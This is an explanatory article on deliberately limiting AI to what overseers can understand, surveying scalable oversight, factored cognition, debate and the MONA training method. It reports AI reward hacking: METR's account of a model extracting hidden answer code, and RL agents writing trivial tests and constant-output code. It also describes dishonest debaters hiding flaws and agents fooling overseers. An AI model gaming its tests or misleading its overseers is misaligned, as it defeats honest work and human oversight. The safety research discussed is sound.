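# Human comprehensibility as a deliberate safety ceiling on AI capability

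## What it means to cap an AI at what people can understand

A comprehensibility ceiling is a limit that developers deliberately place on an AI system so that it uses only answers, steps, plans or designs that people can understand well enough to judge, even if it could achieve more without the limit. Researchers have proposed several versions since the mid-2010s, mostly for future systems that would outperform the people in charge of them.

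A delivery company that spends $100,000 a week on vans and drivers might ask a planning system for a cheaper schedule. The system produces two. The plain schedule saves 8% by grouping the rounds by district and starting two drivers earlier, and the depot manager can check it line by line and see where the savings come from. The opaque schedule saves 20% in simulation. It sends vans back and forth across the city and leaves three parked on Tuesday, and neither the manager nor the engineers who built the system can work out why that is cheaper. Under a comprehensibility ceiling, the company runs the plain schedule and gives up a further $12,000 a week, if the 20% saving is real.

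*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) points out that a strategy nobody can follow may be a good one that people never discovered, or a bad one that scores well because the scoring is unreliable in unfamiliar situations, and that people cannot always tell which. Suppose a hidden fault in the opaque schedule would wipe out the saving and cost the company another $100,000. The opaque schedule would then beat the plain one on average only if the chance that the saving is genuine exceeds 90%. The manager has no obvious way of finding out whether that chance is 95% or 60%.

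The company has two other options. It could trust the measured result, running the opaque schedule for a month and keeping it if costs fall. Or it could improve the overseer, meaning the person, group or AI-aided group that judges what the system does. It might hire a logistics expert, or have a second AI look for weak points in the opaque schedule and explain them to the manager. Researchers call such methods scalable oversight. If the better-equipped overseer comes to understand the schedule, the company can run it without exceeding the ceiling. The ceiling and scalable oversight are therefore compatible, since better oversight raises the ceiling while the system stays limited to what the overseer currently understands. Farquhar and colleagues compare the strategies that experts understand to the area lit by a spotlight. Scalable oversight widens the spotlight, and their own training method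 keeps the system inside it.

### Where opaque schedules come from

Developers train many such systems by reinforcement learning (RL). The system tries actions and receives a numerical reward for each, and training makes the actions that earned more reward more likely. Ordinary RL counts the rewards of a whole sequence, so a move that looks pointless now can become more likely because it leads to a large reward ten moves later. Nobody has to know why the move works, so RL can find things that people missed and can also arrive at schedules that people cannot explain.

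The reward seldom matches exactly what the designers want. If the planner's reward counts only this week's fuel and wages, a schedule can score well by pushing every brake inspection into next week. This is reward hacking, which Farquhar and colleagues define as earning a high reward in a way the designer would not want if they understood it. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) illustrates the problem with an office-cleaning robot. If its reward depends on seeing no messes, the robot might cover them up or disable its own vision. Both tricks are easy to recognise in this example, but postponing brake inspections looks like a saving until somebody works out what the schedule is doing.

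Real systems do this too. METR (2026), which evaluates AI models, tried to estimate how long a software task OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol could complete half the time, measuring length in the hours a skilled person would need. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested on the same setup. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. The estimate was about 11.3 hours when METR counted the cheating attempts as failures and more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes. METR considered none of its figures robust, but it at least knew there was a problem because its staff could recognise the cheating.

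Outcome-based supervision trains a system on final results, so the planner is scored on the week's bill. Process-based supervision scores each step by whether an overseer judges it sound, regardless of the result. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the difference with computer chips. A developer can optimize a chip layout for power consumption and area without knowing much about what makes a layout good, but supervising the process requires detailed expert knowledge of chip design. Ought, a research non-profit, draws the same contrast between trusting a system for its track record and trusting it for its reasoning.

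### Five things that might have to be understandable

A rule that "people must understand it" is incomplete until someone specifies what "it" means. In the delivery company's case, "it" could mean at least five things.

- The answer. The manager checks that the finished timetable delivers every parcel and keeps every driver within legal hours. How the system found it does not matter.
- Each step. The manager follows the derivation move by move and can object to any single one.
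- The plan. This matters once the system acts by itself, for instance by renegotiating fuel contracts over several months. The overseer needs to see what the actions are for and how they are supposed to fit together.
- The written reasoning. Many current models write out a chain of thought, a text they produce for themselves before they answer, and the overseer reads that.
- The inner workings. The overseer understands the computation itself, the millions or billions of numbers inside the network.

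Forty steps can each look harmless even when the plan they add up to does not, so understanding each step is not the same as understanding the plan. A readable chain of thought may also differ from the computation behind it. Uesato and colleagues caution that written reasoning need not represent a model's internal reasoning, most of which happens in the network's activations. Requiring people to understand those inner workings is the strictest standard, and nobody can currently meet it for a large model.

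*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) proposes that independent auditors pick a piece of an AI laboratory's work and question the staff responsible, who must explain it without AI help, as in a thesis defence. If they fail, work that depends on that piece stops until they can explain it. The auditors would expect staff to have a thorough grasp of the design and of how the code behaves, and good familiarity with the findings. They would not expect staff to explain the root causes of a model's behaviour better than the industry generally can. So even this fairly demanding cap does not, for the most part, require people to understand a model's inner workings.

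The proposals also differ a good deal on whether understanding an output "well enough to judge" means verifying it or comprehending it. *Interactive AI Alignment* (2023) defines verifying an output as confirming that it meets the user's objectives, and treats comprehending it as a much stronger requirement. The manager who confirms that all parcels arrive has verified the timetable, but comprehending it also requires knowing why it is cheap and what would make it more expensive.

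### Why the ceiling lies above human performance

A system under the ceiling can still do things that people can't, because people can often judge work they could not have produced. The manager might never have found the plain schedule among the millions of possible ones, but needs only an hour to see that it works.

Judging a solution is usually said to be easier than producing one because producing it requires search. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) describes producing a solution as finding it in a vast space of possibilities, while judging starts with a candidate already given. Anyone who can judge solutions could in principle produce one by generating candidates and testing each, so the gap between the two tasks is the work of searching. The P versus NP question is whether a clever method can always avoid that work. It remains open, but most computer scientists expect the answer to be no.

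The pattern extends well beyond mathematics. *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, an essay defending OpenAI's alignment research, points to sports fans, who can tell who is winning a match they could never play in, and to shoppers, who can compare phones they could not build. Its most careful example is academic reviewing. Writing a paper for NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, takes more than 1,000 hours, while four reviewers spend a total of about 12 hours on it. Yet when two committees judged the same papers, they agreed on whether to accept them 77% of the time. Some of that agreement would be expected by chance, since NeurIPS accepts roughly a quarter of submissions and two committees choosing at random at that rate would agree on about 62%. Reviewing therefore provides a real but noisy signal for a small fraction of the effort of writing.

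*Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) calculates how much a judge's noise reduces the gain from selection in a simple case, where a system generates many candidates and keeps the one its judge scores highest. If the judge's scores correlate with true quality at some value ρ, the expected gain in true quality is ρ times the gain from a perfect judge. In a simulation with ρ at 0.5 and 4,096 candidates, the gain was 50.2% of the perfect judge's. In this benign setting, which treats the judge's errors as random, a mediocre judge still selects a candidate well above average.

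Checking work is sometimes harder than producing it. *Why I’m optimistic about our alignment approach* concedes that writing one's own signature is easier than telling whether a signature is genuine. If a reviewer won't run a piece of code because they suspect hidden sabotage, writing it again from scratch may be less work than confirming that it is safe. Anyone can write a computer program that eventually stops, but no general method can decide whether an arbitrary program will. The examples in which checking is easier also reflect a selection effect, since people prefer to delegate work they know how to check.

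Under the ceiling, an overseer does not have to judge every possible proposal. They can send back any they cannot understand, and a system that can write an obviously sound program has no need to submit a baffling one. This safeguard is only partial, because a flawed proposal can look obviously sound. One built to mislead would look that way, and the overseer would not think to send it back.

The talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks* suggests that AI help may improve an overseer's judgment, because a person can check a possible bug flagged by a second model far more easily than they could have found it. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) defines the task as supervising systems that may outperform us on most of the relevant skills, and reports a small trial. Participants chatted with an often mistaken AI assistant while they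 answered specialised exam questions or spent five minutes on questions about a 5,000-word story. They beat the assistant alone by about 10 percentage points and their own unaided scores by up to 36. The trial used only 100 questions and four participants per task, and the assistant, though unreliable, had not been trained to deceive.

The prospects for oversight look worse when the overseen system is much stronger than its overseer and works against it. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, 2025) modelled chains of oversight in which each trusted model vets a stronger one, which then becomes the next overseer. It measured strength in Elo points, the chess rating scale, where a lead of 400 makes a player roughly a ten-to-one favourite. At a gap of 400, oversight succeeded in 51.7% of cases in a debate game and only 10.0% in a game of spotting backdoors in code, and the rates fell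 further as the gap grew. If those numbers are even roughly right, better oversight will not raise the ceiling to match AI capability, and a developer will have to decide what to do with the capabilities above it.

### Three arguments for accepting the limit

One argument for the ceiling is that an overseer can stop a bad action only by noticing something wrong with it, which requires being able to follow it. An overseer who approves work they cannot follow has therefore not checked it. Bodkin and colleagues call approval of AI-written work without comprehension "meaningless", and they add that volume may overwhelm overseers well before difficulty does, since Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all report that AI writes at least 75% of their new code. The premise that noticing a fault requires following the action is questionable. A crash test can show people who know no mechanics that a car is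 weak, and a clinical trial can show that a drug harms patients before anyone knows how. But tests like these work only for faults that show up during the test and cause harm that people can bear.

Another argument is that any score the designers can write down only approximates what they want, and the harder a system searches for high scores, the more likely it is to find one that doesn't reflect what they want. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* cites an experiment by Gao and colleagues in which a model was trained against a fixed, imperfect judge. The judge's score kept rising while the true quality peaked and then fell, a much worse result than the halved gain in the simple calculation above. If people have to understand a strategy before the system may use it, they can refuse the trick with the brake inspections. Two premises of this argument are open to doubt. Some measures are exact, such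 as the rules of Go, which settle who has won, so a strange move that wins hasn't exploited a flaw in the score. An overseer's judgment is also a measure, so a system trained to satisfy it may get better at seeming clear.

The last argument is that people must understand a system well enough to alter it if they are to stay in charge of what it does. Suppose the city closes a bridge on Wednesday. With the plain schedule, the manager knows why the rounds are grouped as they are, so she moves two of them and leaves the rest alone. With the opaque schedule, she cannot tell which parts depend on the bridge. Article 14 of the EU AI Act already goes some way towards requiring this kind of understanding. It obliges developers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their capabilities and limitations, although Bodkin and colleagues note that it is vague about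 how much those people must understand.

Many practitioners would deny that you have to understand something to redirect it. Boris Cherny, who created Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, describes a stage of AI adoption at which hundreds or thousands of agents run and "you steer by intent and monitor by exception". On that view, the manager doesn't need to edit the opaque schedule. She tells the planner that the bridge is closed and asks for a new one. This works as long as the new schedule does what she meant and somebody notices that the old one has stopped working.

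## Factored cognition: answers built from steps a person can check

Factored cognition splits a hard task into small tasks that people can do and check separately. The comprehensibility ceiling then applies to each step, and the final answer may be something no single person could have worked out. It is one of the older proposals for avoiding the need to trust a result, as a manager does when asking for a new schedule and waiting to see whether it works.

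Suppose the delivery company wants to know whether to replace its 50 diesel vans with electric ones. The person who receives the question asks one colleague what the switch would save in fuel and another what it would add in lease payments. The first colleague splits his question again and asks someone else for the yearly fuel saving on one van, telling her only that a van covers 60 miles a day on 300 days a year, and that diesel costs 20 cents a mile and electricity 8 cents. She answers $2,160, which he multiplies by 50 to report $108,000. The other colleague reports $125,000 in extra lease payments. The person at the top subtracts and answers that the switch would cost the company $17,000 a year. Anyone could check one of these steps in a minute, and nobody needed to see the whole problem.

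When a model writes out its reasoning and then answers, the answer may not depend on what it wrote. Keeping the workers apart can also prevent this. Reppert, Rachbach and colleagues (2023) point out in *Iterated Decomposition* that if a separate worker has to answer from the written reasoning alone, that reasoning must have contributed to the answer.

### HCH and what limits it

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano described an idealized version of factored cognition in 2016. He imagined a man, Hugh, with a machine that answers questions exactly as Hugh would if he had the same machine. Hugh can therefore consult a copy of himself, who can consult another copy, and so on without end. Christiano named the arrangement HCH, for "Humans Consulting HCH".

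A developer could train a model to approximate an endless tree, which nobody can build, through a procedure called iterated distillation and amplification (IDA). Elizabeth Barnes, who worked on these ideas with Christiano, explained it on the podcast AXRP (2021). The developer first trains a model to imitate a person doing small tasks. The person then does a larger task by giving parts of it to that model, and the developer trains a second model to imitate the two working together. The second model does the work of a two-level tree by itself, and each repetition adds to the depth.

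HCH can only do what Hugh can do one step at a time. He must be able to finish each step in the time he gets or see how to split it. A trained approximation of HCH also cannot be more capable than the model that does the imitating, and Christiano did not know whether it would be as capable. He guessed that a system trained to imitate Hugh would probably fall short of the underlying model, while one that searched for the answers Hugh rates most highly probably would not. But searching for highly rated answers also turns up schedules with no brake inspections, so the more capable version is more likely to fool Hugh.

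Christiano wrote in 2016 that "the more guarded the human, the less capable the system", and asked whether a prudent person could have both safety and capability. In a later interview he imagined an AI that defends its design for a particle accelerator with an inscrutable argument about physics. Refusing such an argument, he said, means "permanently foreclosing some large space of possible things your AI could do". Decomposition offered an alternative to refusal, by breaking the argument into many smaller ones that a person could check. In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano gave their ultimate goal as a mechanism for learning "anything that a machine learning model knows". They accepted that each step had to be one a person could check, but hoped this would not limit the answers the system could reach.

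It was disputed early on whether steps could be easy to check and still add up to answers to hard questions. *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal*, a critique that includes Christiano's replies, objects that no single consistent set of choices makes the whole scheme work, because each answer to one difficulty seems to make others worse. One example is the time each worker gets. An overseer can easily check ten minutes of work, but a worker with only ten minutes may be unable to make progress on any interesting part of the problem. If the worker has a year, he can learn the subject, but his step is then as hard to check as the original question.

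### Ought's experiments with people

The research non-profit Ought set out to study factored cognition with human participants. A person who sees only a fragment of a problem is in much the same position as one of Hugh's copies.

Goldhaber and Evans (2020), in *Solving Math Problems by Relay*, had people take turns at mathematical programming problems, each continuing from where the last had stopped, to get a sense of how hard it is to solve problems this way. Some parts of the problems were easy to separate. One participant recalled a problem about prime numbers that needed a fast primality test, which somebody could write in ten minutes without understanding the rest. He also developed new habits for documenting his own projects so that he could resume them faster. However, a relay passes work along a chain instead of dividing it into a tree of subproblems, so it tests how well people hand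 work over more than how well they split it.

Ought also switched from breaking up tasks to breaking up the evaluation of work an expert had already done. Ought (2020) tried this on claims about film reviews. An expert read a whole Roger Ebert review and wrote a claim about it that they were either at least 90% sure was true or at least 90% sure was false. Whether or not the claim was true, the expert supported it with subclaims and supported each subclaim with quotations. A second expert added quotations meant to undermine each step. Judges who had not read the review then each saw a single step and estimated how likely it was to hold. If they found any step weak, the whole claim counted as false.

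The analysis covers 2,722 judgments on 49 of these claims, 24 true and 25 false. Judges who saw only the claim did no better than chance. Ought tried different settings for whose estimate counts for each step, from the most sceptical judge to the most trusting, and how high that estimate has to be. With two levels of support, the best setting classified 34 of the 49 claims correctly. It accepted 10 true claims and one false one, but rejected the other 14 true claims. These figures overstate the method's accuracy, because Ought picked the setting after seeing the results. When Ought used the median judge and required 75% confidence, accuracy fell to 55%, compared with 51% for calling every claim false. The judges also disagreed too much with one another. Ought concluded that the method could tell some valid arguments from invalid ones but was "brittle in its current form, even for arguments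 which only have a few steps".

Ought also looked at why the method accepted false claims. Under one setting it accepted nine, and in eight of those cases the judges had failed to notice that evidence was missing. One claim was that a reviewer was glad to see a film's political statement reach the world despite a ban in China. The subclaims showed that the reviewer discussed the film's politics and was excited that it was spreading. But the reviewer was excited because of the film's artistic treatment of history. The second expert could not point this out, because the rules allowed only quotations, and quoting a review cannot show what it leaves out.

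The van calculation could fail in the same way. Perhaps the city charges every diesel van $1,000 a year. If nobody thinks to ask about the charge, the company gets the wrong answer even though every step in the tree is correct. Switching would save the company $33,000 a year.

True claims failed instead because the evidence for them was too spread out to quote briefly. For example, a reviewer might spend two paragraphs describing scenes that make a film avant-garde without ever using the word. The paragraphs are convincing as a whole, but no short extract from them is. Ought thought larger trees would help with such cases but had not tested this.

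### From human workers to language models

Language models could do the individual steps more cheaply than people, and their mistakes gave researchers a new reason to break questions down. Reppert and colleagues cite Press and colleagues (2022), who found that when models could answer every sub-question correctly, they still got the full question wrong about 40% of the time. Having a model write and answer follow-up questions narrowed that gap.

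Reppert and colleagues at Ought built decompositions for its research assistant, Elicit, which answers questions about scientific papers. They started with a two-step program in which one model picked the most relevant paragraph of a paper and another answered from it. They ran the program on papers for which they had the right answers, inspected the intermediate outputs to see where it had failed, fixed that part and repeated the process. Accuracy on papers they had held back for testing rose on every task.

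| Task | Answers tested | Starting program | Final program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did this medical trial use a placebo? | 48 | 71% | 98% |
| What was the placebo? | 20 | 25% | 65% |
| Which experiments does the paper report? | 50 | 40% | 70% |
| Which groups did each experiment compare? | 50 | 55% | 86% |
| How well did participants stick to the treatment? | 135 | 53% | 70% |
| Questions about language-processing papers | 100 | 38% | 69% |

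The visible steps helped the developers diagnose errors. In the placebo task, the starting program wrongly reported "no placebo" for 14 trials, and the developers could see that the first model had missed the passage that most clearly mentioned the placebo every time. They tried two remedies. One copied their own way of reading a paper, by listing the groups in the trial and asking whether any of them looked like a placebo group. The other asked the question about each paragraph separately and pooled the answers. Nearly all of the improvement came from the second remedy, so a decomposition that mirrors how a careful person thinks is evidently not always the one that works.

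The results are less impressive than they look in the table. A simple search for words such as "placebo" and "open-label" scored 94% on the first task, though only 10% on describing the placebo. Much of the gain on the other tasks came from finding the right passages in long papers and from showing the model sample answers, which a newer model may not need. The developers also always had the right answers to compare with, which an overseer of a system beyond human ability would not have.

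Reppert and colleagues expected that without much better tools, "outcome-based training will eventually crush process supervision performance-wise". They hoped machines could take over almost all of the decomposing and supervising while people could still, in principle, understand how a task was solved, which is a much weaker condition than having someone actually check.

### How errors build up

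Small steps are useful only if nearly all of them are right. If workers get each step right 99% of the time, the chance that all 100 steps of an argument are right is 0.99^100, or about 37%. If three workers do each step and the majority answer counts, a step is wrong only when at least two workers are wrong, which happens about 0.03% of the time if their mistakes are independent. All 100 steps are then right about 97% of the time.

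The weak assumption is that workers make mistakes independently. People with the same training tend to fall for the same trick question, and three copies of one model are more alike than any three people. Suppose that one mistake in ten is shared, so that something misleads every worker on one step in a thousand. The 97% then drops to about 88%. Adding more workers will not raise it much above 90%, because they would make the shared mistakes too. Ought's judges made this kind of mistake when they repeatedly overlooked the same missing evidence.

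In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) applied voting on an extreme scale, using the Towers of Hanoi puzzle. The player must move a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, without ever putting a larger disc on a smaller one. Twenty discs need at least 1,048,575 moves. Leading models working alone had managed five or six discs, which take 31 or 63 moves, but their performance collapsed when more discs were added.

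The team gave every move to separate calls of gpt-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model. Each call received the general strategy, the current position and the previous move, and returned the next move and the position after it. The system repeated the calls for each move until one reply was three votes ahead of every other, and it completed the whole puzzle without an error.

The mathematics behind this is simple if there is only one tempting wrong answer at each step. When a call is right with probability p, the right answer wins a race to a lead of k votes with probability

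1 / (1 + ((1 − p) / p)^k).

The chance that the entire run is correct is the chance of getting one step right, raised to the power of the number of steps. With p at 99% and 1,048,575 steps, a lead of three votes gives about a 34% chance of a perfect run, and a lead of four gives about 99%. The required lead grows only logarithmically with the number of steps. But the formula depends on p being above one half. If a model is more likely to give the wrong answer than the right one at some step, more votes make the mistake more certain.

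Meyerson and colleagues tested whether the model's errors were independent. In two runs over 10,000 sampled steps, the model never got the same step wrong in both. In the full run, however, one step needed 18 rounds of voting. Very long replies were wrong about 10% of the time, compared with roughly 0.1% for short ones, so the system discarded any reply that was too long or badly formatted. If it had tried to repair them, the first two votes would both have been wrong much more often than independence predicts.

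This is strong evidence that decomposition can make execution reliable, but much weaker evidence for factored cognition as a way of finding things out, because the strategy was in the prompt from the start. Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge this, separating execution from insight and leaving insight mostly to future work. They did try a version in which models choose how to split the problem and vote on the splits, and they call its results on long multiplication promising.

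No person checked the moves either, which would take about 2,900 hours at ten seconds each. A person can understand the strategy and the rules of the puzzle, and that is enough only because the strategy is known to work. Meyerson and colleagues argue that narrow steps also make a system safer, since each call gets little information about the world and collusion between calls is harder. That seems right, but nobody can tell from a single step what the whole task is for, so somebody still has to judge the plan.

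### Problems that may not come apart

In 2022 the alignment researcher John Wentworth argued that people cannot split most hard problems into parts. He accepted that production lines and competitive markets divide work very well, but objected that a safety strategy built on decomposition needs nearly every problem to be divisible. Each subproblem has to be divided too, and one that can't be can make the whole effort fail.

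Insight is a natural candidate for thinking that can't be divided into small steps. A mathematician who has spent years on a subject may see at once which approach will work, and it isn't obvious which ten-minute tasks would add up to that judgment. Barnes and Christiano ran into a version of this problem. They observed that experts are justified in being 90% confident of far more things than they can prove to a layperson step by step, because their confidence often rests on experience and on concepts the layperson lacks.

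Some of Wentworth's readers took him to be saying that adding people to a project gains nothing. They replied that this is plainly false, because companies do things no individual could, largely by dividing the work. The reply is fair, but work is easier to divide in a company than it was in Ought's film experiment. Employees stay for years, learn one another's vocabulary and can walk over to ask what somebody meant, while a worker in the experiment had one step and no memory of the other steps.

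A better test might be whether people who have never read a textbook can work together to solve its hardest exercise when each person has limited time. One defender of factored cognition admitted that he did not expect a small group to manage this, and doubted that Ought had expected it either. The plan had always been to use much larger trees, with machines writing the decompositions and reusing stored answers. That plan is reasonable, but it means that failures with small groups are weak evidence against factored cognition, and that researchers won't learn much about large trees until somebody builds one.

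### Flaws that nobody can find

Even when a problem divides cleanly into steps, the overseer may be left with an argument that is wrong somewhere. Barnes and Christiano found this while testing debate, a relative of factored cognition in which two AI systems defend opposing answers. The debaters lead the judge along only one path through the tree of arguments, from claim to subclaim, towards the point where they disagree. Their tests used human debaters in place of AI systems.

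They illustrate the difficulty with a debate over whether RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that nobody has factored, has any prime factors smaller than itself. The honest debater shows that a reliable test identifies the number as composite, so it must have some. The dishonest debater picks a number X and claims that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and none above X. At least one of these claims must be false, but the honest debater cannot tell which, because reliably doing so would amount to being able to factor the number. The dishonest debater can likewise insist that the honest debater's proof has a mistake in it somewhere.

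Barnes and Christiano doubted that this trick would fool a judge, who could learn that factoring is far harder than testing for primality. They were more worried about ordinary physics questions, for which they managed to build arguments of this kind every time they tried. To build one, a debater chooses a subclaim that would probably be true if the answer were right and has about an even chance of being true if it is wrong. The debater argues for that subclaim, then repeats the process one level down. After enough rounds, the argument contains a few false statements among many true ones, and neither debater knows where they are. Barnes and Christiano call this an obfuscated argument. If it has 1,000 steps and one flaw, a judge who checks ten at random will find the flaw 1% of the time.

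The judge cannot reject arguments for being long, because honest ones are often long too. Barnes and Christiano laid out two honest arguments that ran to around 30 claims with less than half of the tree filled in. At the bottom of the tree, the two sides might differ only over whether a statement was almost certain or 96% likely. The judge often had to be at least 99% confident to side with the honest debater, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably unreasonable to ask. Ought's judges could not have been that confident, since they could not agree on whether a subclaim followed from a few quotations.

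This undid a hope that dated from the start of research on debate. The original proposal included a theorem that a judge with modest computing time can settle any question in PSPACE by listening to two debaters with unlimited computing power. PSPACE is a huge class of problems that a computer can solve with limited memory, though possibly only after an astronomical time. Real debaters would not be unlimited, but Barnes and Christiano had hoped that clever ones would be enough, because they could unpack only the parts of a vast argument that mattered. They came to see this as "overly optimistic" and concluded that, with limited debaters, a judge can essentially trust only what the honest side has the computing power to verify. Limiting each step to what a person can check therefore also puts a ceiling on the answers. Decomposition may still raise that ceiling well above what an unaided person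 can follow, but an argument has to be small enough for somebody to find a single flaw in it, or robust enough to hold up despite several flaws.

*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains why the problem is hard to avoid. A computation may be short in a form an AI can judge but far too long to write down in a form a person can judge. Debate therefore has to use the short version as a guide to the long one, and the natural ways of doing that leave room for obfuscation.

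Barnes and Christiano suggested restricting debaters to some class of arguments in which they can reliably find flaws, or else learning when to trust a model's trained intuitions without a step-by-step argument. The second option would mean giving up the ceiling for those questions. More recently, theorists have devised a form of debate in which the honest side provably can win without much more computing power than its opponent. The proof requires stability, meaning roughly that small errors in estimating the individual steps do not overturn the conclusion, but Barnes and Christiano were worried about arguments in which a single wrong step is enough to overturn it. One researcher admired the mathematics but thought it should not change anyone's mind much about whether obfuscated arguments are a problem for decomposition.

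## Approval instead of results: from approval-directed agents to MONA

People can take as long as they like to evaluate an argument, but they may have to decide whether to allow an action long before its results arrive. If the delivery company's planner starts negotiating fuel contracts, the manager could wait to see how each contract affects next year's accounts, or she could say now whether signing it looks sensible. Researchers call that early judgment "approval", meaning an overseer's opinion of how useful an action will be, formed before the results are known. An agent that learns from approval takes only actions whose point somebody could see beforehand, so the comprehensibility ceiling applies to its actions and plans.

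### Christiano's approval-directed agents

Paul Christiano proposed in 2014, two years before he described HCH, that an AI could choose all its actions this way. The overseer is again Hugh, and the agent is a cheap AI called Arthur. Arthur estimates how highly Hugh would rate each action if he considered it at length, then takes the one it expects him to rate highest. In chess, a goal-directed program plays the move it calculates is most likely to win, whereas Arthur plays the move it expects Hugh to rate highest, even if it calculates that another is more likely to win.

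Christiano acknowledged that because an action has to look good to both Arthur and Hugh, the quality of the decisions can't exceed the ability of whichever is weaker. He thought this limit was worth accepting because mistakes in the set-up would do less damage. If Hugh is bored and rates actions carelessly, Arthur will behave carelessly too, and Hugh will probably notice. A capable system with a slightly wrong goal is more dangerous, because it can serve that goal better by hiding the error from the people who would correct it. If Arthur turns out to be cleverer than Hugh expected, some of that cleverness goes unused.

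Approval also requires less of the overseer. Hugh only has to rate the next action, whereas someone who gives a powerful system a goal has to be right about which outcomes are good, for as long as the system affects the world. Christiano imagined starting with simple agents and unaided overseers and improving both together, with Hugh approving each change to Arthur's design or even to the choice of overseer. One reader objected that a manipulator might persuade Hugh to hand over the role of overseer.

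Hugh has to set the ratings carefully. Suppose Arthur must either drive across a bridge that has a 1% chance of collapsing or take a detour, and he believes Hugh knows whether the bridge will collapse. If Hugh gives the best action a rating of 1 and everything else 0, driving across has an expected rating of 0.99 and the detour 0.01, so Arthur drives across. Hugh can prevent this by rating a collapse as far worse than a needless detour. If he rates a collapse at −1,000, the expected rating for driving across falls to about −9 and Arthur takes the detour.

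Arthur may also find actions that fool Hugh, just as a search for highly rated answers can in HCH. Christiano proposed making Arthur's thinking subject to approval too, so that Arthur would not look for ways to fool Hugh unless Hugh approved of looking. A critic replied that this only moves Hugh's errors down a level. Arthur also has less room to trick Hugh if Hugh rates one small action at a time. A search through long sequences of actions could find one whose description would brainwash him. An early suggestion was to keep each action too small to contain a whole plan for seizing control.

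### How MONA turns approval into training

Christiano's proposal described how an agent should choose, but left open how to train one. In January 2025, Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a training method with a similar aim, Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA). They presented the peer-reviewed version at ICML, a machine learning conference, later that year. "Myopic optimization" means that training adjusts each action based only on its immediate reward. "Non-myopic approval" means that this reward includes an overseer's opinion of how useful the action will be later.

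In ordinary RL, training pushes the action at step i towards whatever gives the highest expected value of

r(i) + γ·r(i+1) + γ²·r(i+2) + … + γ^(T−i)·r(T).

Here r(i) is the reward at step i, T is the last step, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Setting γ to 0 leaves r(i) alone, which is the myopic objective. A planner trained on that would never pay for a brake inspection, since the cost comes now and the benefit later. MONA therefore splits the immediate reward into two parts and maximises

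r_I(i) + r_A(i),

where r_I is what the task itself pays at that step and r_A is the approval. If the manager can see why an inspection is worth having, she approves of it, and the planner learns to book one.

Suppose an agent writes software in two steps. It first writes tests for a program, and an overseer scores the tests. It then writes the program, which earns a score for passing those tests. The scores are as follows.

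| The agent writes | Score for the tests | Score for the code | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy tests | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.9 |
| Thorough tests | 1.0 | 0.6 | 1.6 |

Ordinary RL maximises the sum of the two scores, so it teaches the agent to write easy tests. MONA trains the test-writing on the first score alone, which is 1.0 for thorough tests and 0.9 for easy ones, so the agent learns to write thorough tests. It then learns to write the best code it can for whatever tests it has. The overseer doesn't need to work out that easy tests are part of a trick, as long as she scores them slightly lower than thorough ones.

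Farquhar and colleagues state the general point as a theorem about incentives. An agent has an incentive to control something if it could score higher by controlling it. To find these incentives, one can draw arrows from an action to everything it affects and trace which paths lead to a reward used to train that action. Under ordinary RL, the agent has an incentive to control every later state of the world and every later reward, while under MONA it has an incentive to control only the state that the action immediately produces and the two rewards for that step.

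Approval is still on that list, so the agent has an incentive to make an action look more promising than it is. The theorem also covers only what training rewards. An agent could happen to take the first half of a reward hack because it looks good by itself, and then exploit it. Or the developers might have given the model a character that leads it to pursue hacks its RL training never encouraged. Farquhar and colleagues say that MONA offers no guarantee. They construct a small decision problem in which an agent that looks one step ahead earns 91 and one that looks two steps ahead earns −91, which shows that a longer view does not always bring a higher reward. This makes it hard to prove anything simple about which hacks a short horizon excludes, though they think an agent is much less likely to find a harmful hack by accident than by optimizing for it.

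The method can still produce an agent that outperforms people. Suppose the approval for each action equals the reward an expert could expect to collect from that point on. Farquhar and colleagues prove that a perfectly trained MONA agent then does at least as well as the expert, because at every step it can choose a better action than the expert would have chosen. An agent that merely imitates the expert can't do that. If the approval instead reflects the best possible continuation, MONA finds the best possible policy. Real overseers will fall well short of that, so the result shows that the ceiling depends on the quality of their approval but gives little indication of how high it will be.

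### Three experiments

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary RL in three small environments they built to make reward hacking possible. In each, both methods received the same rewards and differed only in whether a later reward could influence an earlier action.

One experiment follows the pattern of the software example. Gemini 1.5 Flash, a small Google language model, had to solve short Python problems. It first wrote ten tests for each problem, and a fixed copy of the model rated whether they were valid and correct, but wasn't told to consider how much of the problem they covered. The model being trained then wrote code and received a reward for the share of its own tests that the code passed. Because the model could already solve such problems, the team told it to behave as a "bad programmer" to leave room for improvement in training. They believe this subtly affected what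 it learned.

After about 500 training steps, the agent under ordinary RL typically repeated one trivial test ten times. For a problem about sorting a list of numbers, it tested only an already sorted list and wrote code that returned its input unchanged. Later in training, it wrote code that returned the same answer for every input. It earned a higher measured reward than the MONA agent, but its code did worse on thorough tests the team had held back. The MONA agent wrote more varied tests and code that sorted the list.

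Daniel Filan questioned this result when he interviewed David Lindner, one of MONA's developers, on his podcast AXRP in 2025. A trivial test can be as correct as a thorough one, so if the rater scored only correctness, MONA would give the agent no reason to prefer thorough tests. Lindner replied that the rater probably favored comprehensive tests to some extent, although its instructions didn't mention them, and that the team had not tried rewarding correctness alone. He considered this preference realistic, since a person who couldn't judge the tests properly would still find it odd to see ten copies of the same test.

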